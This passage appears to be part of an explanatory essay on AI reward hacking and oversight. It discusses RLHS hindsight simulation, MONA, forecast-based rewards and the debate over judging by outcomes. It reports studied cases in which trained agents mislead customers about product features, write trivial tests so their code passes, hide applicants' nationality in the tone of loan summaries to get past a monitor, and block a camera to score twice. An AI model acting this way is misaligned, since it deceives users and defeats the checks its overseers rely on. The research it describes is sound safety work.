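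Chai and colleagues instead trained a small model by rewarding the quality of its research. After each stage of a forecast, a second AI model that doesn't know the outcome scores how well the first searched, weighed the evidence, drew inferences, set its probability and kept a record. Each stage earns a reward between 0 and 1, or −1 if the forecaster made up facts or committed another serious error. On 229 ForecastBench questions that had resolved by September 16, 2026, the trained model had a Brier score of 0.151, compared with 0.192 before this training and 0.184 for OpenAI's much larger GPT-5.5. A version trained on the same scores with a different algorithm reached only 0.176, so the size of the improvement is uncertain.

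This avoids the wait, but the reward again depends on what an evaluator recognizes when it makes its judgment. A forecaster could learn to write research notes that the second model scores highly without becoming more accurate. Developers can detect this by continuing to check forecasts against outcomes, as Chai and colleagues did, at least for questions that resolve soon.

### Rare harms, new actions and searching agents

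Contest scores are almost useless for judging forecasts of rare harms. The superforecasters' score on ForecastBench is based on 57 resolved market questions. Suppose two forecasters each assess that many actions, and each action has an independent 1 percent chance of causing harm. One forecaster correctly says 1 percent every time, and the other says 0.1 percent. There is a 56 percent chance that none of the actions causes harm, in which case the second forecaster gets the better score despite underestimating the risk tenfold.

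Forecasters also do worse when the past is a poor guide, because they usually start from how often similar things have happened and adjust slightly. Astral Codex Ten reports that top human forecasters and AI systems have underestimated AI progress every year. In summer 2026, for example, they gave AI only a 5 percent chance of solving one of the Millennium Problems, a set of famous mathematics problems, by the end of the year. Some experts count these errors as one large miss, since all the questions depended on the same trend, and expect better forecasts in future. An evaluator has a similar difficulty with an agent that finds a new way to do a task, because there are no earlier cases to count.

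The contests also differ from oversight in that nobody chooses the questions to exploit a forecaster's mistakes. Suppose the payments company's forecaster is right about every kind of patch except one. For that kind, which makes up one in 200 ordinary patches, it estimates the risk of a break-in at 1 percent when the true risk is 20 percent. This mistake raises the forecaster's average Brier score by about 0.0002, roughly a hundredth of the gap between the best AI systems and the superforecasters in early 2026, so no contest would detect it.

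Suppose a company trains a coding agent on forecasts of whether its patches will lead to break-ins, and the forecaster puts the risk at one in 100 for a kind of patch that actually leads to a break-in one time in five. If patches of that kind also run faster, the training will push the agent towards them until it writes nothing else, an instance of the optimizer's curse. The company would learn of the mistake only from the break-ins, or from checking those patches by some other method.

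## Showing the evaluator a simulated outcome

Developers can show the evaluator a plausible simulated result of an action, rather than a forecast such as a 10 percent risk of a break-in, and then ask for a rating. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues at Princeton University call this *reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation* and test it on chatbots that give advice.

Showing the evaluator a simulated outcome is meant to address the problem in the angry-letter example, where the user rates advice by what she expects from it and the chatbot's answer shapes that expectation. Liang and colleagues call such a rating *foresight feedback*. They call the behaviour it teaches *positive illusion*, in which the chatbot invents or exaggerates good points and omits or plays down bad ones. Anderson and colleagues similarly argue that preference labels from single sessions reward agreement and face-saving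 language.

### Foresight value and hindsight value

Let *z* be the user's state of mind when the conversation ends, including whatever the chatbot has led them to believe, and let *s* be the state of the world at that moment. EU(s, z) is the user's expected utility, a discounted sum of rewards over the next N steps, if the world is in state *s* and the user acts on *z*. The two values average EU over different beliefs about *s*:

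- foresight value = the average of EU(s, z), with *s* drawn from b(s | z)
- hindsight value = the average of EU(s, z), with *s* drawn from P(s | w)

Here *b* is the user's belief about the world. P is the belief of a *world model*, an AI model that predicts what will happen, and *w* is the information that model has. Both formulas contain EU(s, z), because what the user does next depends on the conversation. In the foresight value, the conversation also affects the outcome the user expects. Developers can keep the conversation from affecting *w* by leaving it out of the world model's prompt.

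In the letter example, the chatbot's praise leads the woman to give the letter an 80 percent chance of success, so its foresight value is 6. A world model that gives it the correct 30 percent produces a hindsight value of −4, so the phone call ranks higher with a value of 2. Even a poor world model that puts the letter's chance at 50 percent gives it a value of 0, which still ranks the call higher. The ranking goes wrong only if the estimate for the letter exceeds 60 percent. The chatbot can raise the woman's estimate by praising the letter more warmly, but this doesn't change the world model's estimate.

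The paper makes the surprising claim that hindsight helps even when the simulated outcomes come from the AI's own world model. Liang and colleagues argue that the world model's errors don't depend on what the chatbot tells the user, so the chatbot has no incentive to distort them. That is right, but training can still exploit errors that the chatbot can't change. If the world model always gives angry letters a 70 percent chance of working, the ratings will favour letters, and the chatbot will learn to recommend them. The coding agent in the previous section exploited its forecaster's one blind spot in the same way.

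Liang and colleagues also prove a bound on the error an evaluator makes by looking only N steps ahead. If each reward lies between r_min and r_max and the discount factor is γ, the estimated difference between two policies is off by at most γ^(N+1) · (r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ). With rewards between −1 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the error is at most 6.3 after 10 steps and 0.09 after 50. With γ = 0.99, guaranteeing an error of at most 0.09 takes about 760 steps. The bound covers only the error from stopping early and assumes that the simulator simulates those N steps correctly.

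### Televisions, restaurants and courses

The researchers built three settings in which a chatbot advises a customer: an online shop, restaurant recommendations and a platform for online courses. Each setting has ten categories, such as televisions, Italian restaurants or data science courses. In each scenario, the customer chooses among three options, each with a price and eight features. A listing may mark a feature as present or absent, or leave it unspecified. Only the chatbot sees the full listings, so the customer, who has one firm requirement, has to ask about it. In some scenarios, the customer also sees the prices.

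To collect the training data, the researchers had a language model play the customer:

1. The customer talks to the chatbot.
2. The customer picks one of the three options or none of them.
3. The world model supplies the result, such as whether the television meets the requirement.
4. The customer gives feedback, knowing both the conversation and the result.

The customer visits two stores and says which gave the better service, because real shoppers tend to compare a service with earlier ones. In *partial hindsight*, the customer gets limited information about the outcome, and in *oracle hindsight*, all of it. For comparison, the researchers trained other chatbots on *immediate feedback*, which skips the third step.

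*True utility* is 0 if the customer chooses nothing and −1 if the choice misses the requirement. Otherwise it is the lowest price of any option that meets the requirement, divided by the price paid. One customer needed a television with 8K resolution. Option A had it for $1,860 and option C for $1,438. Option B cost $1,010, but its listing didn't specify the resolution. Choosing C scores 1, and choosing A scores 1,438/1,860 = 0.77. The chatbot trained on immediate feedback told the customer that B had 8K resolution and was the cheapest, and the customer bought it. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight recommended C.

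The chatbots were Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B, two small open models. The much larger Llama-3.1-70B played the customer and served as the world model. For each chatbot and task, the researchers collected 10,000 comparisons for training and 1,000 for validation, and tested on 1,200 further examples.

### Higher ratings and worse purchases

The table shows the results for Llama-2-7B in the shop. The researchers rescaled satisfaction to run from −1 to 1, the same range as true utility. PPO is a standard reinforcement learning method that trains the chatbot against a reward model, while DPO trains it directly on the comparisons.

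| Feedback used in training | Satisfaction (PPO) | True utility (PPO) | Satisfaction (DPO) | True utility (DPO) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate | 0.97 | −0.71 | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| Partial hindsight | 0.41 | 0.18 | 0.35 | 0.18 |
| Oracle hindsight | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.33 | 0.23 |

After PPO training on immediate feedback, customers were almost perfectly satisfied but would, on average, have done better to buy nothing. The lowest possible score for a purchase is −1, so an average of −0.71 means that at least 71 percent of customers bought something that missed their requirement. DPO did less harm, and the difference was statistically significant.

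Both kinds of hindsight made the advice useful on average, but far from ideal. If a feature is equally likely to be listed as present, listed as absent or left unspecified, at least one of three options has it in about 70 percent of scenarios. A perfect adviser would average about 0.7, roughly three times what the best of these chatbots achieved.

The researchers tested their claim about the AI's own world model by having Llama-2-7B simulate the outcomes as well. After PPO, the chatbot reached a true utility of 0.12, compared with 0.18 when the larger model simulated the outcomes and −0.71 with no simulation. In the restaurant and course settings, where they trained Llama-3-8B, immediate feedback again raised satisfaction and lowered true utility, while hindsight raised it.

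### Two hundred people in the same shop

The researchers then recruited 200 people online to act as customers in ten shopping scenarios. Half used a version of Llama-3-8B trained on immediate feedback, and half used one trained on partial hindsight. Each person asked about features or prices, read replies that the researchers had generated in advance, and either bought something or left. They rated the service before and after learning whether the product met the requirement. Buyers could then keep the product or return it, and the researchers counted a return as regret.

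| Measure | Immediate feedback | Partial hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the result (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the result (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Users' first ratings of the two chatbots barely differed, so a developer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the better one. Among users of the chatbot trained on immediate feedback, there was no significant correlation between a person's first rating and the value of what they chose. This is the paper's best evidence for the diagnosis because it comes from real people.

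The study is weaker evidence about lasting satisfaction. Participants played a role with a requirement the researchers had assigned, and they learned the result within minutes. People who bought nothing received no further information, so anyone who left because a chatbot wrongly denied having a suitable product never learned of the mistake.

### Truthfulness outside the shop

The researchers trained Llama-3-8B only on shopping conversations and then tested its general truthfulness. On TruthfulQA, which asks a model to choose between a true answer and a false one that people often believe, the model did better when trained with partial hindsight than with immediate feedback. The table gives scores from two other test collections, HaluEval and TrustLLM.

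| Test | Before training | After immediate feedback | After hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval: recognizing invented answers to questions | 0.57 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| HaluEval: recognizing invented claims in summaries | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| TrustLLM: avoiding invented claims, average | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.50 |
| TrustLLM: answers that shift with the user's preference (lower is better) | 0.685 | 0.700 | 0.667 |
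| TrustLLM: refusing to reveal private data | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.71 |

On HaluEval, the hindsight model scored about the same as the untrained one, so most of its lead over the model trained on immediate feedback exists because that training lowered the other model's score. The gains on TrustLLM are larger, especially for private data. Learning to oversell televisions surprisingly affected these very different tasks, though several of the differences are small enough to be chance.

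### What the simulator knew

In the training experiments, a language model gave all the feedback. The researchers checked it against people in ten scenarios, each judged by 30 participants. The model preferred the same store as the majority in every scenario, and its purchases matched people's 95 percent of the time. With only ten scenarios, a model that agreed with the majority just 74 percent of the time would still match it in all ten about one time in 20. Majority votes also hide differences between people, and Liang and colleagues suggest that later versions should simulate outcomes for individual users.

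The more serious limitation is that the simulator had almost nothing to predict. A television's listing, for example, already states whether it has 8K resolution. The January 2025 version of *RLHS* describes this step as giving the evaluator "ground truth information about the outcome", while later versions describe a world model that simulates it. The experiments are therefore good evidence that evaluators give better feedback once they learn the truth, but much weaker evidence that a model can work out consequences nobody has written down. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple query to a model may not capture cause and effect in long, multi-stage processes.

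The paper's own example of a failure shows what can happen when the simulation leaves out a consequence. A customer wanted the cheapest dishwasher with adjustable racks. Option A had them for $950 and option B for $770. The chatbot trained on partial hindsight said that only A met the requirement, and the customer bought it. Partial hindsight didn't cover the other options, so the customer couldn't learn about B. The purchase scores 770/950 = 0.81, which is much better than buying a dishwasher without the racks. But although the chatbot had stopped lying about the feature, which the simulation would have exposed, it concealed a cheaper option that the simulation didn't cover.

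### Simulating a year for each patch

Suppose the payments company has a model simulate a year of operation for each patch before the evaluator rates it. If a break-in occurs in 10 percent of the simulated years with the fast patch, the average ratings are 4 for the fast patch and 7 for the slow one, the same as after a real year. The company gets these ratings without waiting a year or losing any data.

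The calculation assumes numerical ratings, but Liang and colleagues collected comparisons, which can fail when harm is rare and severe. Suppose the evaluator compares one simulated year of each patch. By the usual formula for preferences, an evaluator who sees no break-in prefers the fast patch 88 percent of the time, and one who sees a break-in almost never does. The fast patch therefore wins 0.9 × 0.88 = 79 percent of the comparisons. A reward model that sees only the patches would learn to score the fast one about 1.3 points higher, although it is worth 3 points less, because a comparison records which patch won but not the size of the loss. The shopping experiments largely avoid this problem because a bad purchase hurts the customer about as much as a good one helps. The company could avoid the problem by showing the evaluator 100 simulated years of each patch at once. About ten of those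 years would include a break-in for the fast patch, and the evaluator would then prefer the slow patch about 95 percent of the time.

A simulation, like a replay of ordinary traffic, won't show the break-ins unless it includes attackers and predicts that the patch lets them in. If the break-ins are missing, the evaluator would still give the fast patch a 9, but with more confidence. A model that can predict the break-ins could warn the evaluator instead. Simulation adds most when the evaluator wouldn't understand the warning. For example, the evaluator who saw nothing wrong with rounding every currency conversion down would understand a simulated fine from the regulator.

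A simulator of patches is also harder to protect from the agent's influence. In the shop, the chatbot's words could affect the result only through the customer's choice among four answers, so the researchers could leave the conversation out of the world model's prompt. The company can't leave out the patch, because the simulator has to work out the patch's consequences. An agent could learn to add a comment calling the deleted check redundant, and a language model might then simulate a year in which nothing goes wrong. Running the patch in a test copy of the system would avoid this, but only for harms the copy can reproduce. Rewarding good simulated results may also teach an agent to arrange them over several steps. Judging each step in advance is meant to prevent this form of reward hacking.

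### Simulated users in recommender systems

Developers of content recommendation systems have a similar problem with delay and also use predicted reactions as rewards. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) describes a method for recommending Pins, the images that users save on Pinterest. One model predicts whether a user will open a recommended Pin, and a second predicts what the user will do after opening it. The reward comes from these predictions and is meant to keep users on the site. It accounts for more than a single click, but a Pin that harms someone who keeps coming back can still earn a high reward.

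*World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) trains a recommender on the reactions of a simulated user. To check the simulator, the researchers changed users' past ratings in a category they strongly liked from five stars to one, and the simulated reactions changed to match. In long simulated runs, the trained recommender earned more reward than an untrained version of Qwen3-235B, a large language model. However, the simulator awarded that reward, so we can't tell from the comparison whether real users would have been better off.

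The paper attributes 48 percent of the simulator's errors to chance or to circumstances missing from the data and describes the simulator as a useful stand-in for users, "not an oracle". A larger model trained on the same records would probably still make many of those errors.

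## Rewarding only what the evaluator can foresee

A developer can also leave real and simulated outcomes out of training and reward an action only for the good the evaluator expects from it. In 2014, Christiano described an *approval-directed agent*, which estimates how highly its evaluator would rate each available action if the evaluator thought about it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. In a chess game, such an agent plays the moves its evaluator thinks are good, even if it has found better ones.

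Christiano accepted this limit because he expected the mistakes to be milder than those of an agent with the wrong goal, which has a reason to hide the error from anyone who might correct it. He thought an agent whose evaluator rates carelessly would do careless work, and people would soon notice. The experiments by Wen and colleagues are evidence against this for agents trained on the ratings people actually give, because hurried evaluators were given more convincing wrong answers.

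The ratings also have to reflect how much is at stake. In Christiano's example, an agent is considering driving across a bridge. It thinks the bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, and it believes its evaluator knows whether the bridge is sound. If the evaluator gives 1 to the best action and 0 to all others, the agent expects 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for a detour, so it crosses. If the evaluator instead gives 1 for a safe crossing, 0 for a detour and −1,000 for a collapse, the agent expects about −9 for crossing and takes the detour.

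### Optimizing one step at a time

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a training method for agents that work in many steps. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval, meaning training is short-sighted while the evaluator looks ahead.

They target *multi-step reward hacking*, in which an agent follows an undesired strategy that needs at least two steps together to get a high reward. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action is enough, as when a chatbot flatters its user. Christiano's alarm-disabling agent is a multi-step example. Switching off the alarms gets no reward by itself, but it raises the agent's reward later, when an attack goes unrecorded.

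In state sₜ, ordinary reinforcement learning favours the action aₜ that maximizes

r(sₜ, aₜ) + E[γ · r(sₜ₊₁, aₜ₊₁) + γ² · r(sₜ₊₂, aₜ₊₂) + …].

The sum runs to the last step of the episode, γ is the discount factor, and E is the average over everything that might happen. The later terms give the agent credit today for a reward next week. MONA removes them and favours the action that maximizes

r(sₜ, aₜ) + A(sₜ, aₜ).

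Here A is the approval, the evaluator's estimate of how much the action improves the prospects for the rest of the task. Developers can record an agent's runs as usual, cut each run into one-step episodes, add the approval to each step's reward and then train normally. The agent can still learn long plans, because the approval rewards it at every step for making the next move in a plan that makes sense to the evaluator.

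### What the agent has reason to control

An agent has a *control incentive* over something if it could get more reward by controlling it directly. Farquhar and colleagues draw an arrow from each cause to its effects, and prove that an agent has this incentive only if a path of arrows leads from its action, through that thing, to a reward used in training.

Under ordinary reinforcement learning, an action affects the next state of the world and, through it, every later state and reward. The agent therefore has an incentive to control all later states and rewards, including any alarms and sensors that affect them. Under MONA, the agent is trained only on the immediate reward and the evaluator's approval. By Theorem 3.1, it has an incentive to control the immediate state, the immediate reward and the approval, but nothing that comes later. It still has a reason to make the evaluator think well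 of the current action.

The theorem describes what training rewards, but does not guarantee how an agent will behave. A model may hack because of habits or goals it acquired elsewhere, or it may take the first step of a hack because that step happens to look good, then discover the rest. Farquhar and colleagues could not prove that a shorter horizon always means less hacking, or even that a longer one always earns more. In an example they constructed, an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91, while one that looks two steps ahead earns −91.

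### An agent that writes its own tests

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three experiments, using the same rewards for both. The first two used Gemini 1.5 Flash, one of Google's smaller models.

In the first experiment, the agent wrote ten tests for a Python problem and then a program to pass them. A language model scored the tests for validity and correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The program's reward was the share of the agent's own tests that it passed, minus 0.002 per character of code. The reward for the tests counted a tenth as much as the program's reward.

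With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to write correct but trivial tests. If the task was to count something in a list, it might test only an empty list, then submit a program that always returned zero. An example with invented numbers and the experiment's weights shows why this earns more reward. Thorough tests might score 0.95 and lead to a 200-character program that passes 80 percent of them, while easy tests might score 0.85 and lead to a 40-character program that passes them all.

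| First action | Reward for the tests | Reward for the program | What ordinary training counts for the first action | What MONA counts for the first action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough tests | 0.095 | 0.80 − 0.40 = 0.40 | 0.495 | 0.095 |
| Easy tests | 0.085 | 1.00 − 0.08 = 0.92 | 1.005 | 0.085 |

Over ten training runs of each method, the agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning got higher measured rewards, but the MONA agents wrote better programs, judged by tests that the agents never saw.

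In the calculation, MONA favours thorough tests only because they score slightly higher at the first step. David Lindner, one of the researchers, told AXRP that this was probably true in the experiment too. The model that scored the tests was told to check only correctness, but he thinks it also favoured more comprehensive tests, as a person might. The team did not run a version that rewarded correctness alone. If easy and thorough tests had scored the same, MONA would have given the agent no reason to prefer either, and the result would have depended on which kind it tended to write at the start.

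### Loan decisions with a hidden nationality

In the second experiment, the agent summarized a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected the loan using only the summary. The researchers invented the applications and labelled each one "accept" if income exceeded expenses and "reject" otherwise. They then flipped 30 percent of the labels at random and assigned nationalities to match the final labels. Cash flow therefore predicted the correct answer 70 percent of the time, while nationality always predicted it.

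A decision received a reward of 1 if it matched the label and −1 if it didn't. An agent that ignored nationality could average at most 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, while one that used it could average 1. A second model rated each summary from 0 to 10 for references to nationality, and each point reduced the agent's reward by 0.1.

In five training runs, the agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning scored above 0.4 with almost no penalties. When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, these agents' scores fell sharply, so nationality must have affected their decisions. The agents had learned to hide it in the tone of the summary. For a Welsh woman with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the agent wrote of a "very low debt-to-income ratio". When the researchers changed "Welsh" to "English", it wrote of "very little disposable income" and called for further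 checks. The labels were "accept" for the Welsh applicant and "reject" for the English one.

The MONA agents scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to their decisions. They had the same monitor, but training did not reward the summary for the decision that followed, so they gained nothing by hiding the nationality. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the penalty stopped the agents from mentioning nationality but not from using it, which shows the danger of training against a monitor this way.

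### Blocking the camera

The third experiment, Camera Dropbox, is a game on a small grid. The agent gets a point for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each move. A camera ends the game when it detects a box going in, so the designers expect one point per game. The agent can get two by first pushing a box in front of the camera to block its view.

The researchers based the approval on the expected future reward of a policy that plays as intended, then added random errors of various sizes. An agent optimized one step at a time did not learn to block the camera, but agents with longer horizons did. When the approval contained large errors, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all, but some horizons still let it do well without hacking. In a harder version, where blocking the camera took up to three boxes, hacking appeared only at longer horizons. Training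 with MONA also corrected an agent that began by blocking the camera in every game, so the method could remove the trick as well as keep an agent from discovering it.

This experiment gives little evidence about whether real evaluators can provide good approval, because the researchers calculated the approval from a reward that already penalized the second box. In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the calculated approval with a learned one. He trained two simple classifiers on sampled moves, one to predict intended play and one to predict hacking, and used the difference between their predictions as the approval.

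| Behaviour | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA with exact approval | MONA with learned approval, best run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocks the camera and scores twice | 91.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Pushes in one box, as intended | 7.7% | 99.9% | 11.9% |
| Neither | 0.7% | 0.1% | 88.1% |

The first two columns come from data that Farquhar and colleagues released, so they are not an independent replication. The last column describes an agent that rarely completed the task. It trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original study, and Heath ran most settings only once. He points out that an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. More training might have made this agent better at the task or taught it to block the camera.

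### One-step errors and moves nobody would foresee

MONA would not help the payments company choose between its two patches. The agent submits a patch in a single step, and an evaluator who does not expect a break-in would still prefer the fast one. Single-step hacking also remained possible in the programming experiment, where an agent could write a program that looked up the expected answer to each test. The experiment penalized long code to discourage this.

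Farquhar and colleagues argue that single-step hacking is usually easier to detect and that developers should make each step small enough to evaluate accurately. Lindner adds that a long series of steps can lead an agent into situations that people don't understand, where people may trust the measured reward more than their own judgment. MONA would help the payments company if, for example, the agent disabled error reports in one step and earned a bonus for low error counts a month later. It would not credit the bonus to the earlier step, and an evaluator would probably see no good reason to disable the reports.

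MONA also gives up good actions whose value the evaluator can't recognize. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Experts at first thought its move 37 in the second game was a blunder. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would have had great difficulty learning that move. The payments company would likewise lose the random delay before retrying a payment, because its evaluator didn't recognize the benefit.

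Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, doubts that Move 37 is a good example. Lee took the move seriously, and commentators seemed to understand it after some thought. Filan says that people puzzled by AlphaGo-style opening moves often came to accept them after looking about ten moves ahead, in a game that lasts around 200. Lindner similarly finds it much easier to recognize a good research proposal than to come up with one. They agreed that one could measure the performance lost by rewarding only what the evaluator can foresee by training a Go program with approval based on a strong amateur's judgment of positions and seeing how far it surpasses the amateur.

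In theory, a MONA agent does at least as well as an expert if the approval for each action equals the future reward the expert would get after it. If the approval instead equals the future reward under the best possible policy, MONA finds that policy. But that policy is best only by the measured reward, so if blocking a camera earns the most, a perfect forecast of that reward would teach the agent to block cameras.

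Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025. They thought developers could still detect and correct most reward hacking, and should improve their monitoring first. OpenAI's experience in 2026 weakens that argument, because its staff saw a warning before the attack on Hugging Face and let the evaluation continue. Farquhar and colleagues made an exception for safety rules where even rare, disguised violations would be unacceptable, since ordinary training against a weak monitor can teach an agent to evade it.

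### When approval comes from a simulated outcome

Liang and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion when they showed evaluators simulated outcomes to stop chatbots from flattering customers. Farquhar and colleagues reply that flattery is a single-step problem, which developers could address by helping evaluators judge better, and that feedback based on outcomes can bring back multi-step hacking.

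The loan experiment tested this. After the agent wrote a summary, a model that training no longer changed made the loan decision, and the score for that decision served as the approval for the summary. The agent still learned one step at a time, but it soon began to convey the applicant's nationality through the tone of its summaries. The tone influenced the second model, so its decisions came to depend on nationality.

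Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the evaluator, not on its actual consequences. But their experiment changed more than one thing: the approval came from an outcome, the agent's text could influence that outcome, and the score rewarded decisions the designers did not want.

The agent's influence on the estimate seems to explain the difference from the shop experiments, where the world model never saw the conversation and so the chatbot could not sway it. In the loan test, the frozen model could base its estimate only on the summary.

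But an agent can benefit even if it has no influence on the estimate. Farquhar and colleagues describe an evaluator who bases approval on the price in a prediction market. Traders notice the nationality hidden in a summary and correctly predict a high score, so the evaluator approves the summary without knowing why they expect it to do well. The agent learns to hide nationality even though nobody has observed an outcome or misled the traders.

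The important question is whether the agent can raise the estimated score without raising the true value. In the shop, the score was close to what customers wanted, so influencing the result mostly meant giving better advice. In the loan test, the score was wrong, so even an accurate forecast of it was harmful. Forecasting break-ins is safer than forecasting a performance score because a break-in is itself the harm.

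Filan described the danger in terms of how much the evaluator knows. The table applies his argument to the loan experiment, using the highest possible average scores as the approval.

| What the evaluator realizes about a summary with a hidden nationality | Approval for an honest summary | Approval for the summary with a hidden nationality | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.4 | 0.4 | No reason to hide nationality |
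| It will lead to a higher score | 0.4 | 1 | To hide nationality |
| It will lead to a higher score because it reveals nationality | 0.4 | Less than 0.4 | Not to hide nationality |

An evaluator who learns a little more can therefore give worse feedback. Lindner agreed that MONA would fail in the middle case, but he thinks that case is less likely than the other two when a person imagines the future step by step, because someone who can foresee the high score will usually see how it comes about. He accepts that a prediction market could fail this way. Filan's other example is an agent that hands its task to a second program. The evaluator can check that the program has the right objective and expect it to succeed, but cannot foresee its methods.

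Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, made a related objection in 2020, which Filan discussed with Lindner. In his example, an agent writes the first paragraph of a book, and the evaluator imagines the finished book selling well without realizing that it will be propaganda for AI. The evaluator then rewards the first step of a harmful long-term plan. Lindner replied that such a plan could be the best one under MONA, but that training is unlikely to find it, because the first steps of a harmful plan usually look odd and score worse than a sensible alternative. This reply is more convincing for an agent that learns by trial and error than for one that already has a long-term goal and understands its evaluator.

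Farquhar and colleagues rank six ways to construct approval, from the safest to the least safe.

| How the evaluator decides on approval | Hacks that can still earn approval |
|---|---|
| Imagines finishing the task personally and asks whether the action helps | Those that look like progress to the evaluator |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Those that look useful to the evaluator |
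| Asks a better forecaster, such as a prediction market | Those that the forecaster foresees but does not explain |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and uses the score | Those that the evaluator completes without realizing it |
| Lets the agent finish the task in a simulator and uses the score | Those that work in the simulator |
| Lets the agent finish the task in the real world and uses the score | All those that ordinary reinforcement learning would reward |

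They used the second method in their main language-model experiments and expect it to be the right choice in many cases. The frozen model in the loan test corresponds roughly to the fourth, as do the shop experiments, in which the customer completed the task by choosing a product. The ranking is based mostly on argument, because the experiments tested only a few of these methods.

### The case for judging by outcomes

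Kazeev and Phan (2026), in *Position: Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, argue that developers should optimize for outcomes instead of approval wherever they can observe outcomes. For a business plan, developers would measure whether the business succeeds. Kazeev and Phan acknowledge that agents can game both targets but think approval is much easier to game. An agent can win approval by producing whatever the rater likes, but it can game an outcome only by exploiting the gap between the outcome and its measurement. To narrow that gap, they suggest choosing the measure before the agent produces anything, using proper scoring rules for forecasts, and checking the agent's process as well as its results.

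The shop experiments support their point about approval, since training on immediate ratings produced satisfied customers and bad purchases. But the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues show how far an agent can exploit the remaining gap. In Camera Dropbox, the designers fixed the measure in advance, and the agent got around it by putting a box in front of the camera, without flattering anyone. A monitor checked the loan agents' process, but with ordinary training they learned to get past it.

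Kazeev and Phan also concede that judging by outcomes can reward deception. Patients who have too much confidence in a treatment may take it more reliably and recover more often, so an agent trained only on recovery could learn to exaggerate. Kazeev and Phan would therefore make honesty a rule that no good result can override. Enforcing that rule still requires an evaluator who can recognize a dishonest answer.

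Neither side's experiments settle which gap is larger, because Farquhar and colleagues set flattery aside as a single-step problem and Liang and colleagues' chatbots had no cameras or monitors to tamper with. Developers could combine the two approaches by showing an evaluator the whole simulated sequence of events and asking them to judge the action, without using the simulated score as the agent's reward. Lindner expects people to be more sceptical of a simulated future than of a real one that has already influenced them. For example, if an agent offered someone a pleasant drug that clouded their judgment, they might reject it after watching a simulation in which they took it and rated the agent highly.

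For the payments company, the simulation could show the evaluator a break-in they would not have imagined. In the loan experiment, it might have shown them very little, because each summary looked reasonable by itself. An evaluator would have had to compare the Welsh applicant's summary with the English applicant's to see what the agent was doing.
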